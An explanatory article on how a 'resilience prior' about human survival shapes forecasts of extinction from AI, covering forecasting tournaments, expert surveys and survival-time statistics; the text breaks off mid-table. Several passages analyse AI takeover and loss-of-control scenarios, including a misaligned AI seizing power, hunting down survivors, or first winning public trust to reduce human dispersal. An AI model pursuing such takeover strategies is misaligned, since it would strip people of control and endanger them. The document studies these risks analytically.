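# Human resilience as a prior in estimates of extinction risk from AI

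## What a resilience prior is and where it enters a forecast

A resilience prior is a starting belief that human extinction is unlikely from any given cause, because humans are numerous, live almost everywhere, adapt well and have survived everything so far. Many people who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity start from this belief, which is one reason some of their estimates are very low. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

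The simplest argument from human resilience is that about eight billion people live across every continent and many remote islands, so whatever kills most of them will miss some, and the survivors will adapt and have children. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, says he gave his team a version of this argument as a hypothesis to disprove. He calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* argues that widespread species do better in disasters such as asteroid impacts, because a species that loses one habitat can persist in another, and that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal.

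Every premise here describes humans rather than the threat to them, so the argument applies to asteroids and plagues as readily as to AI. For the same reason, it may need revising once someone specifies the threat.

### Priors, base rates and reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, explain the vocabulary with car insurance. An insurer quoting a price to a new customer doesn't yet know how she drives, so it looks at other drivers in her city and finds, say, that 5 in 100 had an accident last year. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases that the insurer treats as comparable. The 5% is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among them. The prior is the insurer's belief, before it learns anything more, that this customer has a 5% chance of an accident.

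Evidence then moves the prior. Suppose a device in the car records a lot of hard braking, and suppose 40% of drivers who go on to crash brake like that, against 10% of drivers who do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 17%.

With a prior of 0.1%, the same evidence would have raised the estimate only to about 0.4%. A forecaster with a very low prior needs very strong evidence to reach a much higher estimate, so the forecast depends a good deal on where the prior came from.

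The customer also belongs to the class of 19-year-old drivers and the class of people who own her model of car, and each class has its own accident rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) opens its discussion of frequencies with that passage. Insurers can tolerate this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% with the choice of data.

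The method fails for human extinction because the reference class of past human extinctions is empty. Any human who checks the record will find no extinctions, however great the danger was, because if humans had died out 50,000 years ago, no human would be here to check. Researchers call this bias an observation selection effect.

Lesser disasters do have base rates. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate falls to about 0.2% a year. A forecaster could extrapolate from these rates to extinction, but no event in the data came close to killing everyone, and the last few thousand people may be far harder to kill than the first few billion. Asteroids are a partial exception because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and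 have a physical model of how often asteroids of different sizes strike. They can use it to extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen, but nobody has a comparable model for AI.

Forecasters therefore look at the extinctions of other species, at earlier technological upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or at accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they conclude that no usable reference class exists. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, thinks that even unusual events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to some broader class from which a forecaster can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness comes in degrees, but they think extinction by AI is much more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind.

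Their essay mainly criticizes high estimates, but if their argument is right, it also weakens the case for low ones. "Humans have survived every past hazard, so they will probably survive this one" is also an inference from a reference class, in this case ice ages, eruptions, plagues and wars.

People who choose different reference classes can disagree for a long time. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk argue for eight weeks. Neither side changed its view much. The two sides had different priors. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely, while the worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction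 for less intelligent ones. One of the main remaining disagreements was whether killing every living human would still be difficult for an advanced AI.

### Five outcomes that people confuse

"AI doom" can mean several things, and a resilience prior protects against some of them much better than others.

| Outcome | Meaning | Protection from human numbers and dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A large share of humanity dies. The 2022 tournament drew the line at more than 10% of humans within five years. | Weak. Billions can survive a catastrophe, and it still counts as one. |
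| Collapse | States, industry and technology fail on a large scale and for a long time. | Moderate. Scattered survivors may rebuild. |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that hold decisive power, whether or not anyone has died. | Very weak. |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery. | Strong against extinction, weak against permanent subjection. |
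| Extinction | Every human dies. Some forecasting questions also count a fall below 5,000 people. | Strong, if the prior is sound. |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for global disruption does not establish collapse, and evidence for collapse does not establish extinction. People live in so many places, and depend on infrastructure to such different degrees, that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why nobody would manage to survive and adapt. The resilience prior is, in effect, the expectation that this explanation will usually be missing.

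Loss of control is a separate question from survival, because humans could permanently lose control to a powerful AI system while all eight billion of them were alive and healthy. Whether they can stop such a system depends on who commands the power stations, factories, armies and networks. A fishing village on a remote island makes it more likely that somebody survives, but it doesn't improve the odds that anybody can switch the system off.

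Loss of control does not have to end in mass death either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity among the possible results, but adds that the results need not be catastrophic. It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and notes that even when regaining control is impossible, extinction will not always follow.

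Surveys often don't separate these outcomes. The standard question to AI researchers asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody and someone who thinks it might rule over a comfortable but permanently powerless humanity could both answer 30%. A resilience prior should greatly lower the first person's estimate but barely change the second's. The survey answers also aren't directly comparable to the tournament's extinction forecasts, because the two groups answered different questions.

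### Where resilience enters the calculation

Splitting the forecast into three factors makes the role of the prior easier to see. For some fixed date, such as 2100:

P(extinction by AI) = P(sufficiently capable AI) × P(it causes a global disaster or takes control, given that) × P(no one survives, given both)

The formula adapts one from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), in which a disaster must get past three layers of defence to cause extinction: prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global disaster from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the chances of getting past each layer. In the version for AI, the middle factor covers both prevention and response, and a separate factor gives the probability that the technology arrives at all.

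In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by 2100 and a 10% chance that such AI causes a global disaster or takes control. Because she thinks humans are very resilient, she gives only a 2% chance that nobody survives if it does. Her estimate of extinction risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A colleague agrees with her about AI but thinks that human dispersal would offer little protection, and puts the chance of no survivors at 50%. The colleague's estimate is 2.5%, twenty-five times as high. Both think there is a 5% chance of a disaster or takeover, which most people would find alarming. A reader who saw only their extinction estimates would probably guess that they disagreed about the technology.

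Resilience mainly affects that last factor. It may also lower the middle one slightly, because a society that adapts quickly has a better chance of containing a disaster early, but it does not affect whether anyone builds the AI.

The estimates of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, show that one factor can change without the others. In May 2025 he thought catastrophe likely but extinction vanishingly unlikely, because "Humans are genetically diverse, geographically diverse, and remarkably resourceful." Two months later, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* put his estimate at about 3%. He still called humans resourceful and diverse, but he had watched Elon Musk's company xAI struggle to control its Grok 4 model. He now thought it more likely that a reckless and powerful person would spread a badly controlled AI across the world, which is a change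 in the middle factor. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so a 3% estimate means he must also see at least a 3% chance that nobody would survive if things went that wrong.

The final factor can be low for reasons other than resilience. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems (systems working against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die, and literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25% likely. He thinks that AI systems with all the power and no motive to spare humans would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing humans would take very little of their resources, so even a weak motive might be enough. His estimate therefore depends mostly on the AI's preferences and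 little on human resilience. It also applies only to takeover. Human dispersal could matter much more in a disaster that AI causes without taking control, such as an engineered pandemic.

Multiplying the factors does not require them to be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a two-step version. But people can forget the conditions when they fill in the numbers. Suppose that "sufficiently capable AI" in the example comes in two equally likely strengths. The weaker kind has a 2% chance of causing a disaster or taking control, and would always leave survivors. The stronger kind has an 18% chance, and would leave no survivors in 4% of those cases. Nine in ten of the disasters would come from the stronger kind, so the final factor is 3.6% and the answer is 0.18%. Using the averages for the two kinds, a 10% chance of disaster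 and a 2% chance of no survivors, would wrongly give 0.1% again. An AI that has beaten the defences against takeover is probably more capable than the average AI, and forecasters have to judge human resilience against that more capable AI.

The defences also affect one another, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model. They give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which might delay research on a treatment but might also happen to protect people from an attacker who is trying to reach everyone.

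### The question of transfer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also ask how a hazard could physically reach every human being. It could be everywhere at once, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere, or people could carry it with them, like a virus with a long incubation period. Otherwise, it would need extraordinary luck to reach everyone unless an agent directed it. They call the directed case agency risk and allow that the agent might be a machine. Such an agent could foresee people's survival plans and act against them.

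Most of the hazards in the human record were not directed at anyone. Volcanoes and plagues cannot search for the people they missed. Human attackers have hunted down particular peoples, but none with the means to reach the whole species has tried to. Dispersal worked so well in the past partly because nothing was searching for the people it protected. Vermeer reports that none of the extinction scenarios his team constructed could happen by accident, but this is reassuring only to the extent that nothing capable of carrying one out would do so on purpose. A goal-directed AI might, or it might, as Greenblatt fears, remake the places where people live for some purpose of its own. The question of transfer is how much of the confidence humans have gained from surviving undirected hazards is justified against such a threat.

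## Forecasts and the reasons forecasters gave for them

The estimates of 0.38% and 3% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants wrote down their reasons as well as their numbers, which makes it a good record of how forecasters apply the resilience prior to AI. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated how likely each danger was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans, and how likely it was to cause extinction, defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000.

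Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team split existential catastrophe into these two outcomes. Someone who expected AI to take over but leave most people alive could therefore have given both a low probability.

### How the tournament worked

Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments, and the organisers, who hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, gave prizes for good ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the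 generalists had materially changed the other side's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because nobody can check them for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Participants scored higher when these predictions were more accurate. There is some evidence that people who do well at this are also accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about the distant future.

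### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100, along with the superforecasters' medians for other dangers. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a long discussion of biological threats might spread dangerous information.

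| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction-to-catastrophe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Natural events other than disease, such as asteroid impacts | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 1 in 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
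| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | about 1 in 560 |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | about 1 in 9 |

The last column divides the published median forecast of extinction by the published median forecast of catastrophe. Nobody in the tournament forecast this ratio directly, but it gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expected a catastrophe to kill everyone. It is only rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of everyone's own ratio. It approximates the final factor in the three-part formula, the chance that nobody survives.

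Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. By their estimates, about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. They evidently thought humans would be much less resilient to an AI catastrophe than to a nuclear one.

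The experts' estimate of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of this gap comes from the chance of a catastrophe, which the experts put 5.6 times as high. They put the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction only 1.4 times as high. Adopting the experts' figure for that second chance alone would have raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from 0.38% to just 0.53%, while adopting their estimate of catastrophe alone would have raised it to about 2.1%. So the resilience prior lowers the superforecasters' estimate a good deal, but it lowers the experts' estimate by nearly as much, and it cannot be the main reason the two groups disagree.

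The superforecasters' ratio also rises with the forecast date, from 1 in 100 by 2030 to about 1 in 24 by 2050 and about 1 in 6 by 2100. Subtracting their 2050 medians from their 2100 medians leaves 1.4 percentage points of catastrophe and 0.35 points of extinction for the second half of the century, a ratio of 1 in 4. For the experts, the same subtraction leaves 7 points and 1.9 points, also about 1 in 4. Differences between medians are even rougher than ratios of medians. Still, the most likely reading is that superforecasters were confident that humanity would survive any disaster caused by the AI of the 2020s, but no more confident than the experts about the AI of the 2070s.

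Human resilience made more difference among the superforecasters themselves. The 16 who ranked in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring gave a median of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, not far below the whole group's 2.13%. Their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the group's figure, which made their ratio of extinction to catastrophe about 1 to 21. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, a ratio of 1 to 12.5, but five people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

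Hadshar gives a reason for caution about inferring that the best forecasters trust most in human resilience. Under reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict others' forecasts, superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly measure familiarity with that community's opinions. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

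The samples have problems too. A reader commenting on Hadshar's summary pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The same reader noted that a question's wording can easily sway people who are not used to very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another. Other participants complained in the comments that some teammates made little effort, including some who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

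Superforecasters took AI seriously even though they gave low estimates of extinction risk. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### The resilience prior in the teams' own words

Several rationales contain the resilience prior almost in full. One team reported that the most common argument against extinction was that even a hostile superintelligent AI would find it "incredibly resource intensive to track down and kill enough people". Another team cited "humans' ingenuity, proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions" and humanity's spread across the whole earth. Some members of a third team thought that killing nearly everyone would be very improbable under "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

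Other teams tried to count the likely survivors. One observed that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples, who depend on nobody else, number about ten thousand. The second figure is twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team argued that a single uncontacted tribe, if it fully isolated itself, would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme bioweapons. A tribe of a few hundred would keep the species going for a time, but the tournament would still have counted that as extinction.

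A separate argument is that an AI would have little motive to kill isolated people. One team wrote that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village, and that an AI that feared being switched off would not see such places as a threat. Another team compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI would also have no reason to wipe out. Thousands of people live in places where an AI would have to hunt them down deliberately, with "no rational incentive to expend this effort". This argument and the one from logistics support each other, because an AI with little to gain from killing isolated groups would be put off by even a moderate effort. Both become weaker if the effort required falls, or if isolated survivors could one day become a threat.

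Some forecasters also expected people to fight back. One team wrote that an AI trying to secure mines, chip supplies and robot factories would have to contend with the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers. This defence would work earlier than dispersal, by stopping a disaster before it became global.

Forecasters who gave higher estimates had two kinds of answer. The first was that an AI might have better means of killing than anyone has today. Hadshar lists engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and self-replicating nanobots among the mechanisms that teams proposed, and one team added that advanced AI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated". That last claim is hard to evaluate, because a sceptic can fairly ask for a mechanism that would work, and the claim is that nobody can describe one yet.

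The second answer was that an AI could kill everyone without trying to. One team imagined an AI that lowered the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another thought that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. A third suggested that rival AI systems might fight over the future and wipe out humans as a by-product. The AI would not have to find anyone in these cases, and a loss of oxygen would affect even a villager in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. The argument from motive therefore doesn't apply to these scenarios, but they assume an AI powerful enough to alter the whole planet and free to do so for as long as it takes. They give a forecaster who doubts that assumption no reason to give up the resilience prior.

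### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up project in April and May 2023 was smaller and more intensive. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to give estimates above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups' estimates can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

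At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, which was news from outside the project. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

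The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This definition excludes an AI that rules permanently over eight billion people and a growing economy, so human numbers and dispersal should matter a great deal to the forecasts.

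Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Dividing the estimates of existential catastrophe by these figures, as with the tournament medians, gives about one in eight for the sceptics and about five in eight for the concerned group. The groups differ by a factor of 32 on mass death and by a further factor of about five on whether humanity would recover. Opinions about survival explain more of the disagreement here than in the tournament, but still the smaller part of it. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive an AI catastrophe.

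The groups disagreed about the risk of extinction mainly because they had different expectations about how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics argued, much as the tournament teams had, that killing everyone would be difficult. A sceptic called Gus (all participants appear under aliases) thought that a full nuclear war would be highly likely to kill 60% of people but unlikely to kill 99.99%, and expected much the same of an engineered virus. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, the capital of Nunavut in Canada, where nearly 10,000 people live and which outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Ike calculated that if only the rural subsistence farmers of Papua New Guinea survived, more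 than seven million people would remain. Many in the concerned group took this argument seriously, and several named it when the organisers asked for the sceptics' best points.

Their replies mostly concerned what a much more capable AI could do about those facts. Pascal imagined an AI that first won public support and helped to develop the world until very few people lived in inaccessible places, and that knew exactly where those few were. Such an AI could reduce humanity's dispersal before anyone saw a reason to resist. Riley expected that an advanced civilisation indifferent to the consequences could cause extinction with something like the resources of a small laboratory. Riley also thought that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about the rest either, and might kill them to take their resources, to end their resistance or as a side effect of construction.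 That reasoning would explain why the concerned group expected so few recoveries from mass death.

In a survey of outcomes during the project, the groups disagreed most about AI acting on its own. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction that AI causes unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. For extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The sceptics therefore considered misuse the most likely of the three routes to extinction, while the concerned group considered it the least likely.

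### Base rates and the burden of proof

Neither group thought base rates could settle the matter. Stella, a concerned participant summarising the sceptical case, placed the arguments for AI risk in a reference class of long chains of reasoning with vague concepts and no direct evidence, which have often turned out to be wrong. Pascal replied for the concerned side that base rates help little if AI transforms the economy, for example by producing growth of 15% a year. Wesley, also in the concerned group, noted that "different reference classes point to different priors", and thought this should at least make people doubt an extremely confident starting point. That objection applies equally to estimates of 0.12% and 99%. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived.

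Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humans had existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

A similar disagreement arose over whether extinction or survival requires many things to happen. The sceptics thought extinction required a long chain of events: someone builds a very capable AI, it acquires a dangerous goal, people fail to stop it, and it kills everybody. The product of several such probabilities is usually small. Yael, on the other side, thought *survival* required many things to go right. In a recorded call, the sceptic Blake stressed how complex the world is and how rarely events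 follow anyone's theory. Wesley asked why that should be reassuring, since it was unclear why nearly all unforeseen outcomes should leave humans alive.

The resilience prior is one possible answer to Wesley, but it works only if the new threat resembles past ones, and the two of them disagreed about whether it does.

Early evidence would not have changed the sceptics' estimates very much. The organisers asked what participants would think if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. The sceptics gave this a 0.2% chance and said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 1.3%. James, a sceptic, compared human society to an immune system that responds to each attack, so some sceptics were reassured by society's response as well as by the number of likely survivors. Several of them considered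 even these probabilities alarming, and Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

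Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. In recollections that a reader quoted below Hadshar's summary, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey wrote that many of the other superforecasters had suspected the recent progress was hype, like earlier enthusiasms that ended in disappointment.

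This does not show that cautious forecasters are less accurate in general. Both groups *overestimated* progress in climate technology, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen.

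A person who always predicts that the world will carry on as before will do well on questions like these. The resilience prior is a prediction of this kind, and its perfect record so far cannot show how it would do against a danger that has not yet occurred. The check also found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. It showed that superforecasters were too slow to expect capable AI, but it did not test their views on whether people would survive a disaster caused by such AI.

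### Newer panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results from May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of catastrophe. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

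Superforecasters on the panel give a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts give 62%. The published results do not include a forecast of extinction, so they don't show how many catastrophes the panel thinks humanity would survive.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which combined extinction with disempowerment, had a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard, but asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares gave the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after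 the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Few of them were AI researchers, and they had chosen to attend a talk on this book. The shift came mainly from those who knew less about the subject, and none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

Small changes in wording can affect even specialists' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which two descriptions of human-level AI produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart.

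In November 2026 Kauk reported the answers of 241 AI language models to the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. Kauk does not regard these as independent judgments. The models learned from text that includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

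### What a low estimate depends on as capable AI becomes likelier

In 2022 a forecaster could reach a low estimate partly by doubting that anyone would build very capable AI this century. A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much this doubt contributed. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, they gave a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6% by 2100, and gave 7% by 2200.

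The rise may be partly an effect of wording. The second question did not say that AI had to be the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%. But even if the whole rise is genuine, superforecasters assuming AGI still gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century, so their estimates were low for some reason other than doubt about the technology.

The 2023 project's results support the same conclusion. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, whereas the concerned group expected this in 2045. Many sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people and that AI would be slow to acquire physical abilities.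 They also thought it quite possible that people would build powerful AI and then decide not to deploy it widely. So a sceptic can still give "sufficiently capable AI" a low probability this century if the phrase means AI that can dominate the physical world rather than AI that outperforms people at cognitive work.

It has become harder to doubt that AI could at least do desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Conditional on AGI arriving, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is less demanding than the tournament's.

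Measured capabilities are also rising quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time, up from about one hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks, and they do not test whether an AI could operate a mine or hunt for survivors. The results still make it harder to argue that very capable AI is too remote to worry about this century.

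Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster put the chance of sufficiently capable AI at 25% and the total chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Her estimates of the other two factors, the chance of a disaster or takeover and the chance that nobody survives it, must then have had a product of about 1.5%. If she now thinks capable AI is 80% likely and has learned nothing about the other two factors, her total should rise to about 1.2%. To keep it at 0.38%, she would have to cut their product to about 0.5%, and she would need a reason to do so, such as better methods of controlling AI or new evidence that people would survive.

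The first factor is already 80%, so certainty that capable AI will arrive would increase her total by only a quarter. A change in her views on survival could affect it far more. For example, the median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI progresses rapidly. If one in four such catastrophes leads to extinction, as the AI experts' medians in 2022 imply, the chance of extinction is 2.5%. If humans are as resilient against AI as superforecasters thought they were against nuclear war, it is less than 0.2%.

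## Statistical bounds from how long humans have survived

In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave weight to humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Their method doesn't need a list of hazards, so it covers undiscovered natural dangers too.

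### From a survival time to a yearly rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a rough version of the argument in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If the risk of extinction were 1% a century, humans would have had about a 2 in a billion chance (0.99²⁰⁰⁰) of lasting 2,000 centuries.

The full version assumes that the risk stays constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups of organisms fairly well. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). The same expression gives the likelihood of any proposed rate, meaning how probable the observed survival would be if that rate were correct. A rate of 1 in 100 million a year makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use that rate as a baseline, and look for the rate that would make survival a million times less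 likely:

e^(−200,000μ) = 10^(−6)

μ = ln(10^6) / 200,000 ≈ 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the annual rate is almost certainly below about 1 in 14,000, because any higher rate would give humans less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving as long as they have.

A million to one is a very demanding standard for ruling out an extinction rate. If we instead rule out any rate that makes survival at least ten times less likely, ln(10) ≈ 2.3 replaces 13.8, and the bound drops to 1 in 87,000 a year. The lowest bound emphasised in the paper, 1 in 870,000 a year, also uses the ten-to-one standard but starts the record two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*.

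| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at ten to one | Per century | Bound at a million to one | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.1% | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.7% |
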